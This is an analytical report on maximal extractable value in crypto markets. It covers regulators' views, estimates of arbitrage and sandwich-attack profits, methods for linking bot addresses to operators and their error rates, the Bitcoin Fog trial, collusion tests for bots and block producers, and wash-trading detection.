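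ESMA also argues that front-running can exist even where orders are public, because some parties still see them earlier or in more detail and the block producer controls their sequence. It therefore takes the preliminary view that MEV should be judged by who has an advantage in information or power, instead of treating all arbitrage as benign and all front-running as toxic. ESMA's claim that MEV is a "zero-sum game" fits sandwiches better than arbitrage, because arbitrage can benefit people outside the trade by making prices more accurate.

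Other regulators have been more cautious. ESMA reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, in a 2024 research note, found industry and academia divided on whether MEV is market manipulation, and said it depended on context, behaviour, incentives and outcomes. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, recommended in 2023 that regulators consider whether the people responsible for a service can identify, disclose and reduce MEV. The European Union's crypto law, MiCA, doesn't mention MEV, but rules ESMA proposed under it in 2024 appeared to require crypto firms to report MEV as market abuse, according to Ledger Insights' *Does the EU's MiCA law ban MEV crypto transactions?*

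### When half the trade is off the chain

When an arbitrage bot buys on-chain and sells on a conventional exchange such as Binance, an outsider has to infer that the purchase was half of an arbitrage and then estimate what the sale earned.

For the 2024 study, Heimbach and colleagues applied five tests to 77 million swaps on Ethereum between September 2022 and October 2023:

- The transaction makes a single swap and is not part of a sandwich, an on-chain arbitrage or a liquidation.
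- It bypassed the public mempool.
- It pays the block producer a direct transfer or a substantial priority fee.
- It is the first swap in its direction in that pool in the block.
- Both tokens also trade on conventional exchanges.

Only 2.8 per cent of all swaps passed the test, compared with 58.0, 87.9 and 88.4 per cent of swaps by three groups of bots that earlier research had linked to this kind of arbitrage. The flagged trades totalled 132 billion dollars, nearly 30 per cent of the volume on Ethereum's five largest on-chain exchanges.

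This check shows that the tests catch many trades by known arbitrage bots. It doesn't show how many of the other flagged trades are innocent, and the three known groups account for only half of the total. The clearest support comes from one block in October 2023 that contained 26 flagged swaps worth 6 million dollars. The swaps moved the price of ether in one pool from 1,563.57 to 1,574.15, while the price on Binance rose from 1,564.61 to 1,574.63 USDT. Arbitrage is by far the most likely reason for such a close match.

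Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) estimated profit as well as volume in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*. They included transactions with several swaps, because some bots spread a purchase across pools, and found 8.7 million likely arbitrages between August 2023 and March 2025. To estimate profit, they valued the tokens in each trade at Binance's prices every half second, from one second before the block's scheduled time to ten seconds after it, and subtracted Binance's lowest trading fee.

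The remaining unknown was when each searcher sold. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a bot's selling pushes the price down, so its return should begin to fall once it starts selling. For each searcher, they found when the median return across all its trades peaked, and assumed that it always sold at that moment. The peak came 0.5 seconds after the scheduled time for a searcher called SCP and 1.5 seconds after it for Wintermute. They left out four of the 23 main searchers because those four had no clear peak.

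By this method, the other 19 searchers earned 233.8 million dollars from 7,203,560 trades, or about 32 dollars per trade before tips to block producers. That is just under 0.1 per cent of the 241.7 billion dollars they traded, so if the true selling prices were worse by 0.05 per cent of the amount traded, the revenue would be about half as large. Wu and colleagues describe the figure as an upper bound because they ignore how far a bot's own selling lowers the price it gets. They also excluded trades that never covered the basic network fee, treating them as adjustments to the searcher's holdings. If some were failed arbitrages, excluding them also makes the total too high. Counting any arbitrages that their tests missed would raise it.

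### Who keeps the money

The share of profit that bots pay out in fees varies widely. The first four rows below come from Heimbach and colleagues' study of sandwich attacks on protected orders. The last row is the sum of the tips that Wu and colleagues list for their 19 searchers.

| Trades | Profit before these fees | Share paid in fees |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches, Ethereum private flow | $622,358 | 59.1% |
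| Sandwiches, Solana | $383.4 million | 10.0% |
| Sandwiches, Tron | $901,069 | 28.7% |
| Sandwiches, Base | $3,031 | 20.3% |
| Arbitrage with conventional exchanges, Ethereum | $233.8 million (estimate) | about 61% |

The victim loses the same amount however the bot and the block producer split the profit, and that split can change quickly. One of the two largest private-flow bots on Ethereum, active in 2024, gave block producers 86 per cent of its gross profit. The other, active from November 2025 to June 2026, gave them 37 per cent. Heimbach and colleagues think falling Ethereum fees are the likely reason for the difference.

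EigenPhi's figures for sandwiches and arbitrage on Ethereum show a similar split between costs and profit. ESMA calculates that bots took in 963 million dollars from December 2022 to January 2025 and kept 417 million, so costs took about 57 per cent of revenue. Arbitrage brought in an average of 20.2 million dollars a month and sandwiches 16.8 million. ESMA cautions that little information is available on how EigenPhi produced its numbers.

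A fee may also go to the same business that paid it. SCP and the block builder beaverbuild operate as one business, and SCP pays beaverbuild nearly 90 per cent of the arbitrage revenue it earns in beaverbuild's blocks. Wu and colleagues estimate that SCP made 11 million dollars in those blocks after tips, while beaverbuild kept 67 million after paying validators. Counting only SCP's profit would badly underestimate what the combined business earned.

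Money can also flow back to a searcher off-chain. A searcher that Wu and colleagues call Graves paid $353,100 in tips on estimated revenue of $173,400. The method is meant to overstate revenue, so a private rebate is a plausible explanation for the apparent loss, but the blockchain would not record one.

### The swap of March 2025

On 12 March 2025, an address swapped 220,800 USDC for USDT, which also tracks the dollar, and received only 5,300 USDT. According to Kaiko's *Anatomy of market manipulation in DeFi* (2025), a bot had first sold nearly 20 million USDC into the pool, which pushed the price of one USDC down to 0.024 USDT. The swap ran at roughly that price, and the bot bought its USDC back in the same block.

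The price the trade would otherwise have received is unusually clear, because both tokens are worth about a dollar. The address lost about $215,500. Michael Nadeau, founder of The DeFi Report, calculated that the bot paid $200,000 to a block builder called bobTheBuilder and kept about $8,000, according to the Spanish-language site CriptoNoticias.

This was one of six such swaps that day. ForkLog's *Sandwich-attack victim swapped $732,583 for $18,636* gives the combined amounts and notes that the trader allowed 100 per cent slippage, which means accepting any price. It is hard to believe that anyone wanted this trade, yet the argument from consent, taken literally, would make it fair.

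Some analysts suspected that the trader intended the outcome. According to Ledger Insights' *Are Ethereum block producers using DeFi for money laundering?*, the funds came from addresses that resembled mixers, services that pool many people's money to hide its origin, and some of the wallets had been used only once. If the same person controlled the trader's address and the builder, the swap would have made suspect money look like ordinary income from building blocks.

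Ledger Insights also found that the builder received five other large payments that day, totalling about 440,000 dollars, after a month of mostly small ones. These probably aren't separate evidence, because six attacks on one careless trader would have produced the same pattern. Including the 200,000 dollars, there were six large payments, matching the six swaps, and they total about 640,000 dollars, close to the 714,000 that the trader lost.

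There are also reasons to doubt the laundering theory. The trades were very public, and Nadeau asked why a launderer would pay a builder 200,000 dollars instead of using a mixer, though that objection holds only if the builder was a stranger. A simple mistake is also plausible. A member of Uniswap's staff pointed out that the swap had used an older contract directly instead of going through the exchange's website, where safer limits are suggested. Uniswap's own sample code sets the minimum acceptable amount to zero and warns against doing this in real use, so anyone who copied it unchanged would have had no protection.

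Kaiko and Gogol et al. both describe the swap simply as a sandwich attack. The order of the trades supports that, but it would be the same if one person had made both the swap and the trades around it.

The route the order took would also be useful evidence. When people suspected laundering in the 50-million-dollar swap of 2026, 0xngmi, the pseudonymous head of the data site DefiLlama, told DL News this was unlikely because the order had gone through the public mempool, where any bot could have taken the money. A launderer would have run the same risk if the March 2025 order was also public. If it went only to bobTheBuilder, the suspicion would be stronger, though many ordinary traders also use private channels. Kaiko, Ledger Insights and CriptoNoticias don't report the route, but a saved copy of the mempool might show it.

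Neither the swap alone nor its route would show whether the trader and the builder were the same person. If they were strangers, somebody lost $215,500, but if they were the same person, most of that money never changed hands.

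## Linking many addresses to one operator

The laundering theory about the March 2025 swap depended on whether two addresses belonged to one person. The same uncertainty affects every count of trading bots, because people usually count addresses or contracts, so one operator can look like many agents.

In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach and colleagues counted the sandwich bots on each chain and then, for some chains, worked out how many operators ran them.

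| Where the bots attacked | Bots | Operators after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, private transactions | 7 | 1 |
| Tron | 12 | 4 |
| Base | 4 | 3 |
| Ethereum, public mempool | 195 | Not grouped |
| Solana | 8,631 | Not grouped |

They conclude that a few entities carry out the attacks on protected orders everywhere except Solana. Part of this difference may come from the method, which counts each wallet that makes the front leg of an attack on Solana as a separate "bot". The 8,631 wallets could belong to thousands of operators or to a few dozen.

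Wu's figures on who trades have a similar weakness. The number of addresses doing arbitrage on Ethereum rose from 914 in the last quarter of 2024 to 3,749 in the third quarter of 2026, and the share of trades made by the top fifty fell from 80 to 50 per cent. Wu attributes this to new entrants, for whom AI has made trading software cheaper to write. But existing operators who spread their trades over more addresses would produce the same two changes. Wu replies that the number of addresses active on an average day also more than tripled, from 216 to 711. This is good evidence that operators weren't just replacing old addresses with new ones, but operators running many addresses at once could also have produced the increase.

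Linking two bots can mean showing that they run the same code, showing that they have the same operator, or naming that operator. Shared code shows only that the code has a common origin, since people copy, sell and steal software. A shared operator controls both bots and decides what happens to the profits. Heimbach and colleagues aim to show that bots share an operator, but they don't name any operators.

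### Clues in the record

| Clue | What an outsider checks | Other explanations for a match |
|---|---|---|
| First funding | Which address sent each new account its first money | Withdrawals from the same exchange; one backer financing several traders |
| Deployer | Which account created each contract | A developer who sets up bots for customers |
| Compiled code | How many instructions and functions two contracts share | Copied or purchased code; functions that every such bot needs |
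| Address prefix | Whether addresses start with the same unusual characters | Imitation; shared software for generating addresses |
| Separate targets | Whether the bots stay out of each other's pools | Chance; specialisation; an agreement between rivals |
| Handover | Whether one bot stops as another starts | A better rival driving out the old bot |

These clues differ in how easily someone else could produce them. Anyone can copy a contract's code from the chain or generate an address that resembles another. Creating a contract from an account requires that account's private key, so a stranger can't fake a shared deployer. Payments are less reliable because anyone can send money to any address. The first payment to a new account is better evidence than later ones, since few people know the address exists before it is used.

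Giving tokens to another wallet for nothing is an even stronger clue that the two share an operator. In one Solana sandwich, a wallet spent 0.75 SOL (Solana's currency) on a token and sent all 130,151,136 units to a second wallet in the same transaction. After the victim's trade, the second wallet sold them for 0.75083 SOL. Strangers have no obvious reason to do this, and Heimbach and colleagues treat the two wallets as one bot.

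### Seven bots on Ethereum

The seven Ethereum bots are contracts, so Heimbach and colleagues could compare their compiled code. They converted each contract into a list of instructions and removed those that load fixed values, because two copies of a program may differ only in values such as the owner's address. They then divided each list into overlapping runs of three instructions. The similarity of two contracts is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number found in at least one of them, so two contracts that share 90 runs out of 110 are 82 per cent similar. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the bots formed one group of three and one of four.

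A second comparison used function selectors, the four-byte codes that specify which of a contract's functions to run. The comparison merged the two groups into one at the same threshold.

Heimbach and colleagues write that they can infer from the code alone that all seven bots likely belong to one entity. This goes too far, because shared code doesn't establish a shared operator. The two comparisons also aren't independent, since both use the same compiled files. Some overlap is unavoidable. For instance, any contract that trades directly with a Uniswap v3 pool needs a function with a standard name through which the pool collects payment. Running the comparison on the 195 public-mempool bots would help show how often unrelated bots exceed 75 per cent.

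On Base, the method agreed with the deployment records for all four bots. Two of them are proxies, contracts that forward each call to a second, replaceable contract. One had used 16 versions of its code and the other five. Comparing their instructions did not link the two, but comparing their selectors did, and one account had deployed both. The other two bots had different deployers, and the method left them separate. These results are encouraging, but four bots are too few to estimate an error rate.

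Deployment history is the better evidence on Ethereum too. One account, 0x928…2d9, deployed contracts belonging to six of the seven bots. It also sent money to the account that deployed the seventh.

Heimbach and colleagues think the timing of the attacks alone suggests that a single operator ran six of the bots, which took turns, with one replacing another within a single week. However, their dates show a gap of about nine months between the second bot and the third, from November 2024 to August 2025. The handovers therefore link the two bots from 2024 to each other and the four from 2025 and 2026 to each other, but only the code and the deployer connect the two groups.

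If a developer built and deployed the bots for customers, that would explain both the code and the shared deployer. The handovers make this less likely, because separate customers would have little reason to take turns. Tracing each bot's earnings would help test this further, since a developer would not normally receive all the customers' profits.

The evidence is weakest for the seventh bot. It ran alongside the largest bot instead of replacing it, so only its code and one funding payment link it to the operator. Since it made just 359 of the 30,607 sandwiches, one operator would still account for 98.8 per cent of them without it.

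The bots also differ in ways that could count against a common operator. In Heimbach and colleagues' data, Blink, a service that auctions the right to trade after a customer's order, handled orders from 74 per cent of the largest bot's victims but from none of the victims of the two bots from 2024. They suggest that the operator adapted as the available services changed. But their Blink data only begins in August 2025, so the lack of matches for the 2024 bots doesn't support either view.

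### Nine wallets on Tron

Eleven of the twelve Tron bots trade from ordinary wallets and have no contract of their own, so there is little code to compare. Heimbach and colleagues grouped nine of them using three other clues.

The first piece of evidence is that all nine addresses received their first TRX, Tron's currency, from the same wallet. The transfers ranged from 600 to 3,000 TRX and took place within 38 days in early 2025. That wallet paid only 15 addresses in total. An exchange would have paid far more, so the nine are unlikely to be separate customers withdrawing from the same exchange. The wallet could still belong to a backer who financed several independent traders. Knowing what the other six addresses were used for might help settle this.

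The second clue is the prefix. Four of the nine addresses begin with 0x1f0a. The last four characters of that prefix are hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values, so a random address matches it with probability 16⁻⁴, or 1 in 65,536. The chance that three further wallets all match the first is

(16⁻⁴)³ = 16⁻¹², or about 1 in 280 trillion.

This slightly overstates the case, because nobody chose those four wallets in advance. There are 495 ways to pick four bots out of twelve, but multiplying the chance by 495 still leaves it below 1 in 500 billion, so coincidence is not a serious explanation.

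That doesn't make the chance of separate operators equally small. Someone who wants an address with this prefix needs about 65,536 attempts on average, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. An imitator could do this, and so could several people using the same software with the same settings. The prefix also isn't direct evidence about the other five wallets. Funding connects the two sets, and two of those five received their first money between the earliest and latest payments to the four with the prefix.

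The third clue is that no two of the nine bots ever attacked the same pool. How surprising this is depends on how many pools each bot attacked and how many it could have chosen. If each bot picked three pools at random, there would be no overlap about 72 per cent of the time with 1,000 pools available, but only about 3 per cent of the time with 100. Real bots don't choose at random, and rivals tend to be drawn to the same profitable pools, which makes the separation stronger evidence of a single operator. But the separation would also fit separate operators who had agreed to divide the market, or bots that moved on when they met competition.

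The funding and the prefix are evidence of how someone set up the wallets, and the pools of how the bots behaved months later. Sharing an address generator or a backer would not by itself keep nine traders in separate pools. One operator is the simplest explanation for all three clues, though the evidence is stronger for the four wallets with the prefix than for the other five.

Grouping the nine wallets changes the number of operators more than the distribution of attacks. Together they made 8,560 of Tron's 38,567 sandwich attacks, or 22 per cent. The largest bot, which is not in the group, made half of the total.

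### How often the links are wrong

Address clustering began with Bitcoin, where one payment can draw on several addresses. The sender must sign for each, so in 2013 Meiklejohn and colleagues assumed that all the addresses funding a payment had one owner. They also added a rule for recognising the new address that receives the sender's change, and identified who controlled some clusters by making their own transactions with exchanges and other services.

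An ordinary Ethereum payment comes from one account, so the first rule does not work there. Victor proposed substitutes in 2020. The most effective used the deposit addresses that exchanges assign to individual customers. If two accounts send money to the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer.

*Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) scored the standard Bitcoin rules against a set of about 100,000 addresses labelled with their owners, leaving out those of individuals. The test sampled 500 transactions that each involved at least two labelled addresses, and repeated this with five random samples. The rules gave these average results:

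| | Linked by the rules | Kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner | 42.6% | 15.8% |
| Different owners | 22.7% | 18.9% |

The rules linked 73 per cent of the pairs that had the same owner, but also 55 per cent of the pairs that had different owners. About a third of the links they made were wrong. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair, was 59.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

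These cases were difficult because the addresses in each pair appeared in the same transaction. Two addresses picked at random from the whole chain would almost always have different owners, and the rules would almost always keep them apart. But the difficult cases are the ones investigators need help with. The rules did worst on CoinJoin transactions, in which several people combine their payments to hide who paid whom, and failed to separate any of the different owners there.

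If A and B seem to share an owner, and so do B and C, a clustering program puts all three together. One false link can therefore also create many others. Between two correct clusters of 100 addresses each, it creates 10,000 false pairs. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) applied two rules to another chain, Cardano. The rules produced 19.2 million and 18.5 million clusters separately, but only 8.8 million together. Some were huge "superclusters", and the paper gives false links as the probable cause. One such link may have arisen when software combined several people's signatures in a single transaction.

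False links make the number of operators too low and missed links make it too high, so a plausible count can still contain many errors of both kinds. None of these figures is an error rate for the Ethereum and Tron bots, because Heimbach and colleagues used different clues. Measuring their method's error rate would require a set of bots with known owners, such as bots from trading firms willing to disclose all their addresses.

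### The Bitcoin Fog case

In *United States v. Sterlingov*, American courts had to decide whether clustering was reliable enough for a criminal trial. Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national, was accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that the government said had processed close to $336 million in bitcoin. Part of the case against him came from Reactor, a program that groups addresses by likely owner. Its maker, Chainalysis, sells blockchain analysis to law enforcement.

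The defence tried to exclude this evidence. Fortune (2024) reported that the defence called on an expert from CipherTrace, another blockchain analysis company. At a hearing in 2023, Chainalysis's head of investigations testified that she was unaware of scientific evidence for the software's accuracy.

Expert evidence in federal court must satisfy Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* factors, which include whether a method has a known error rate. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* explains that, under the rule's current wording, the side offering the evidence must show that the evidence is more likely than not reliable. No single *Daubert* factor is decisive, so a missing error rate doesn't automatically exclude a method.

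The trial court admitted the Reactor evidence in an order issued shortly before the trial, according to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). The court gave considerable weight to the software's record in earlier investigations, where information investigators obtained later had supported its groupings. That record is evidence of accuracy, but it can't replace an error rate, because a correct grouping tends to lead to an account or an arrest that confirms it, while a wrong one may lead nowhere and never be recorded as a mistake.

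Keeping the clustering rules secret makes them harder to test independently. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the government opposed releasing details of the rules because Chainalysis was still using them and criminals could learn to avoid them. This concern is reasonable, and it also applies to published methods. An operator who reads how Heimbach and colleagues grouped the Tron wallets can fund each new wallet from a different source.

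The jury convicted Sterlingov on all counts in 2024, and the court sentenced him to 12.5 years in prison. According to Keely's *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence* (2025), his appeal argued that prosecutors had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence to link him to the mixer. L33tz and Baydakova covered the oral argument in May 2026 for The Rage, a news site. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the appeals court has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable. The ruling means that a jury was entitled to consider this evidence alongside everything else in the case, but it doesn't establish how often Reactor is wrong.

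### From an operator to a name

Even a perfect grouping of addresses doesn't reveal the operator's name. The name usually comes from an exchange, because anyone who wants to convert crypto into ordinary money generally needs an account with one, and anti-money-laundering rules in many countries require exchanges to verify their customers' identities. Investigators trace the money to an address the exchange controls, then use a subpoena or similar order to find out which customer's account received it.

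Sterlingov's case followed this pattern. According to the criminal complaint, investigators traced the money that had paid for Bitcoin Fog's web hosting back to accounts at Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange. The blockchain helped them work out which payments to follow, but they got his name from the exchange's account records, which included his contact details.

An outsider can trace a withdrawal to an exchange but not to the customer who requested it, because exchanges pool their customers' money. If the Tron funder got its TRX from an exchange, that exchange may know who was behind the nine wallets. Even then, the account could be in the name of a company, a hired stand-in or someone whose identity documents were stolen.

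## Detecting collusion between bots and with block producers

The nine Tron wallets that stayed out of each other's pools probably have one operator, but a deal between several operators could have produced the same trades. An outsider who suspects collusion has to work out why bots avoid each other or behave alike, and the trades alone are rarely enough to determine that.

### Four explanations for the same trades

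Suppose two addresses could profit from the same arbitrages, yet they never compete for one. There are four possible explanations.

- One operator controls both addresses and has divided the work between them. This isn't collusion.
- Two operators have an explicit agreement. They have communicated and settled who trades where, or how to share the profits.
- Two operators coordinate tacitly. They have never communicated, but each holds back because the other does and would retaliate if it stopped.
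- The bots are independent and respond to the same signal. Each would do the same whether or not the other held back, perhaps because both read the same prices or run similar software.

Competition law in the United States and Europe generally prohibits agreements to restrict competition, but firms that merely anticipate each other's behaviour usually break no law.

| To tell apart | Look for |
|---|---|
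| One operator and an explicit agreement | Who ends up with the profits; who holds the keys; messages between separate owners |
| One operator and tacit coordination | Shared funding or deployers; bidding wars, since an operator gains nothing by outbidding itself |
| One operator and independent bots | Shared funding or deployers; simultaneous changes of code |
| An explicit agreement and tacit coordination | Communication; payments to whoever stays out |
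| An explicit agreement and independent bots | Communication; profitable trades that a bot could have taken alone but left |
| Tacit coordination and independent bots | Whether the others turn aggressive when one bot breaks the pattern, and calm down when it stops |

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. If two colluding operators share their profits on-chain, the payments between them look like one person moving money between their own wallets. An address-clustering program could easily group the two as a single operator, and the results would then show no collusion.

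### Bots that bid against each other

In 2018, Ethereum bots competed for a place in the next block by publicly raising the fee they offered. Daian and colleagues call these contests priority gas auctions. Gas is Ethereum's unit of computation, and bots bid a price per unit in gwei, or billionths of an ether. The researchers had saved the losing bids, so they could study how the bots competed as well as who won.

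The Free Coin trade set off one such auction. Two addresses sent 85 bids in under 14 seconds, starting at about 25 gwei. A bid of 134.02 gwei won, just ahead of one at 133.76. Both bots kept bidding for several seconds after that, eventually bidding more than 8,800 gwei, which would have cost more than the trade was worth. The losing transaction also went into the block, where it failed and cost its sender about 0.0045 ETH.

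Daian and colleagues model the auction as a game between two bots with a prize of 1. Each bot sees the other's bids after a short delay and must wait briefly between its own. Each new bid must be at least 12.5 per cent higher than the bot's last one, the default minimum increase in a widely used Ethereum program. The auction ends when somebody mines the next block, which happens at a random moment, after 15 seconds on average. The loser pays a small cost, c.

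Every raise reduces the profit left to win, so both bots would do better if they raised their bids slowly. In the model's cooperative strategy, they take turns bidding at fixed times and always raise by the minimum. If one bids early or too high, the other immediately bids so much that the auction is worthless to both.

A bot that breaks the pattern gains only if the block arrives before its rival can respond. If the response takes d seconds, the chance of that is

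P(d) = 1 − e^(−d/15)

and the expected gain from cheating with a bid of b is

P(d) × (1 − b) − (1 − P(d)) × c.

Suppose the bid is a tenth of the prize and losing costs a hundredth of it. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, P is 0.7 per cent and cheating loses about 0.4 per cent of the prize on average. With a delay of 3 seconds, P is 18 per cent and cheating gains about 15 per cent.

Cooperation is an equilibrium if, at every turn, a bot earns at least as much by continuing to take turns as by cheating. If cheating is more profitable at even one turn, cooperation fails, because the rival would cheat one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. Daian and colleagues calculate that cooperation could hold on Ethereum, where the bots bid about 0.4 seconds apart and saw each other's bids within about 0.1 seconds. It fails in their example with a delay of 3 seconds.

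The bidding data fit this only loosely. Over time, the typical raise settled at 12.5 or 15 per cent, and Daian and colleagues conclude that the bots were "converging to a more cooperative state", though they don't claim perfect cooperation. But a competitive bot can also raise by the minimum. Daian and colleagues describe "blind raising", in which a bot follows a fixed schedule and ignores its rival, and their description includes steps of 12.5 per cent. The bots also made more raises per auction as time went on, with shorter gaps between them, which is the opposite of what two bots trying to save money would do.

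Better evidence of collusion would be a sequence in which one bot bid too high, a rival retaliated, and bidding returned to small raises in later auctions. The saved bids could show such sequences, but the published analysis focuses on the size and speed of raises.

### Opportunities that nobody contests

Most of the arbitrages in the same data attracted no bidding war, and 75 per cent of the 2,792 auctions had at most two bidders. The bots may have been deliberately leaving trades to each other. Daian and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but favour an explanation they call discouragement, in which bots give up on a certain kind of trade because another bot is better at it.

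To test this, they took the 20 pairs of bots that clashed most often and called the bot that earned more in each pair the winner. The winners' lead grew steadily, and the average loser stopped competing after about 100 auctions. Some of that lead results from picking the winners by their final profits. The losers' departure is better evidence, though a bot that had agreed to leave the market would also stop bidding.

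They also show that the cost of losing limits the number of bidders. If n equally good bots compete for a profit of p, and each loser pays c, then taking part is worthwhile only if

p > (n − 1) × c.

For the Free Coin trade, however, p was about 0.77 ETH and c about 0.0045 ETH. By this formula, more than 150 equally good bots could have bid and still expected a profit. Only two bid, so the others must have been slower, unaware of the trade or unwilling to compete, and the formula doesn't show which.

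Repeating this study on current data would be harder, because many bids now go through private auctions that don't publish the losing ones. On networks that process transactions in order of arrival, the record depends on the kind of trade. According to *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025), a bot that wants to be first in a block keeps replacing a single transaction, so its failed attempts cost nothing and leave no on-chain record. Bots competing to trade just after someone else send many separate transactions, and the failed ones stay on the chain. An outsider who sees only one bidder may therefore be looking at a trade that nobody else wanted or one that was heavily contested.

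### Testing block producers for complicity

A block producer could help a sandwich bot by showing it protected orders or by putting its trades in the right place. The over-representation test looks for signs of this by comparing two shares:

ratio = producer's share of all attacks ÷ producer's share of all blocks

If attacks are unrelated to who produces the block, each producer's share of attacks divided by its share of blocks should be close to 1. A producer with 10 per cent of the blocks and 20 per cent of the attacks has a ratio of 2.

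Heimbach and colleagues applied the test to sandwich attacks on private Ethereum transactions from November 2025 to April 2026. They report that no builder was clearly over-represented. The largest, Titan, built 47.7 per cent of the blocks and had a ratio between 1.13 and 1.24 in every month. Smaller builders' ratios moved above and below 1. For example, beaverbuild, which built only 1.4 per cent of the blocks, had ratios from 0.42 to 1.37.

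Titan's ratio of 1.24 is a larger departure from 1 than it seems, because a builder with nearly half of the blocks can't have a ratio above about 2.1, even if every attack lands in its blocks. The excess also persisted for six months and is too steady to be noise. A possible innocent explanation is that Titan receives more of the private orders that bots want to attack. Dividing each builder's share of attacks by its share of vulnerable private orders, instead of its share of blocks, would test that.

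On Tron, the ratios for individual producers in individual quarters ranged from 0.47 to 1.88, and 90 per cent were between 0.72 and 1.34. No producer's ratio stayed high from one quarter to the next. The extremes are not very surprising, because the data include quarters with as few as 300 attacks and producers with as little as 2 per cent of the blocks. A producer that small would average six attacks in a quarter with 300, and could easily get ten by chance.

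On Solana, by contrast, ten leaders (block producers) produced 15.7 per cent of the blocks in the first period, up to March 2024, but those blocks contained 26.4 per cent of the attacks, a ratio of 1.68. By the period that began in February 2025, the ratio had fallen to 1.01. Heimbach and colleagues describe these as the ten most over-represented leaders. That can't be true of the later figure, because they also count 115 leaders with ratios above 1.5 in the same period. They may have picked the ten by total number of attacks, or followed the same ten over time.

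Their count of all leaders above 1.5 is easier to interpret.

| Period | Leaders with a ratio above 1.5 | Share of attacks in their slots | Attacks that span more than one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to March 2024 | 282 | 50% | 39% |
| March to June 2024 | 27 | 7% | 13% |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | 172 | 16% | 15% |
| February to October 2025 | 115 | 9% | 79% |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 8 | 2% | 96% |

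The drop from 50 to 7 per cent is convincing because nearly every attack in the second period took place within a single block and so had only one producer. The later decline is harder to interpret because, when the two legs of an attack fall in blocks by different leaders, assigning the attack to one of them is partly arbitrary. That would push all the ratios towards 1 even if some leaders were still helping attackers.

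### Why an excess is evidence of exposure

A high ratio suggests that bots could see or reach the orders in a producer's blocks more easily than elsewhere. It doesn't show that the producer agreed to this.

In Solana's first period, Jito, a company whose software many validators ran, held each incoming transaction for up to 200 milliseconds before passing it on, and searchers who subscribed to its feed could read the transaction during the delay. Validators chose whether to connect, so those that did would have had more sandwich attacks in their blocks even if they had no dealings with the bots. Heimbach and colleagues found two distinct groups of leaders in this period, as one would expect from an optional feed. The excess attacks largely disappeared after Jito closed the feed.

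An intruder or an employee may instead be copying a producer's incoming orders. The producer and the bot may also belong to the same business, as beaverbuild and the searcher SCP do, in which case there is no agreement between separate parties. Evidence of an agreement could include access that only one bot had, payments outside the normal fees, or access that ended when the payments did.

A ratio near 1 doesn't rule out collusion by a producer either. Traders and services often send the same private order to several builders. If one builder leaked it, a bot could attack in whichever builder's block came next. The attacks would then be spread across builders roughly in proportion to the blocks each one built, and the test would miss the leak.

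Concentration among builders is similarly ambiguous. Research reviewed in *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024) found that builders with their own high-frequency trading do better when prices are volatile. In the game-theoretic model of *From Competition to Centralization* (2024), builders with better access to private orders come to dominate by outbidding the rest, without colluding. The model can't establish what real builders do, but it shows that dominance by two or three firms doesn't prove they have formed a cartel.

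### Trading with oneself

In wash trading, an operator trades back and forth with itself or a partner to make a market look busy, and nobody's overall position changes. One operator with two wallets can do this alone, so it often involves no collusion. As with collusion, an outsider trying to detect it has to decide whether two addresses are independent.

Public ledgers help in detecting collusion because an outsider can follow tokens from wallet to wallet. Conventional crypto exchanges seldom publish who is behind a trade, so researchers studying them have to look for unusual statistical patterns. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) takes that approach and doesn't try to identify individual wash trades.

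The simplest way to detect collusion is to search for closed loops of trades. For example, wallet A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells them to C, and C sells them back to A, leaving all three wallets where they started. In 2021, Victor and Weintraud searched two Ethereum exchanges, IDEX and EtherDelta, for groups of wallets whose trades cancelled out like this. The method fails when a stranger buys from B before C does, because the loop never closes.

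Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, designed a method that doesn't rely on finding loops of trades. They applied it to Polymarket, where people bet on elections, sports and other events, and trades settle on a blockchain. Each wallet gets a starting score for how consistently it closes its positions before the event is decided. The program then repeatedly replaces each wallet's score with a weighted average of its starting score and its trading partners' current scores, until the scores stop changing. Wash traders should end up near 1, because they keep closing positions and trade mainly with others that do the same.

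Market makers are the main false-positive risk, since they also buy and sell constantly without keeping a position. Take a simplified version that gives equal weight to a wallet's starting score and its partners' scores:

| Wallet | Starting score | Trades with | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash trader | 1 | Another wash trader | 1 |
| Market maker | 1 | Ordinary users, who start at 0.2 | 0.73 |
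| Market maker | 1 | 90% with another market maker, 10% with ordinary users | 0.96 |

A cut-off of 0.9 would correctly separate the first two wallets. It would also flag two honest market makers that happened to trade mostly with each other, a pattern that could become common on an exchange where bots do most of the trading.

Sirolly and colleagues classify nearly 25 per cent of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 as likely wash trading, and flag 14 per cent of its 1.26 million wallets. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60 per cent in December 2024. Over the whole period, the share was 45 per cent for sports markets but only 3 per cent for markets about crypto. Polymarket charged no trading fees and didn't verify identities, and many users expected it to reward active traders with a new token, so wash trading was cheap and potentially lucrative.

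The researchers acknowledge that they have no ground truth, but they found independent support for the algorithm's results. The algorithm uses only trades, and it caught large clusters of wallets that were also linked by direct transfers of money or shared display names. Some of these clusters had tens of thousands of wallets, and they traded almost entirely within themselves. They typically lost money overall because outsiders sometimes intercepted their trades, and a real market maker wouldn't accept such losses for long. This evidence is convincing for the large clusters but weaker for small groups without shared names or direct transfers.

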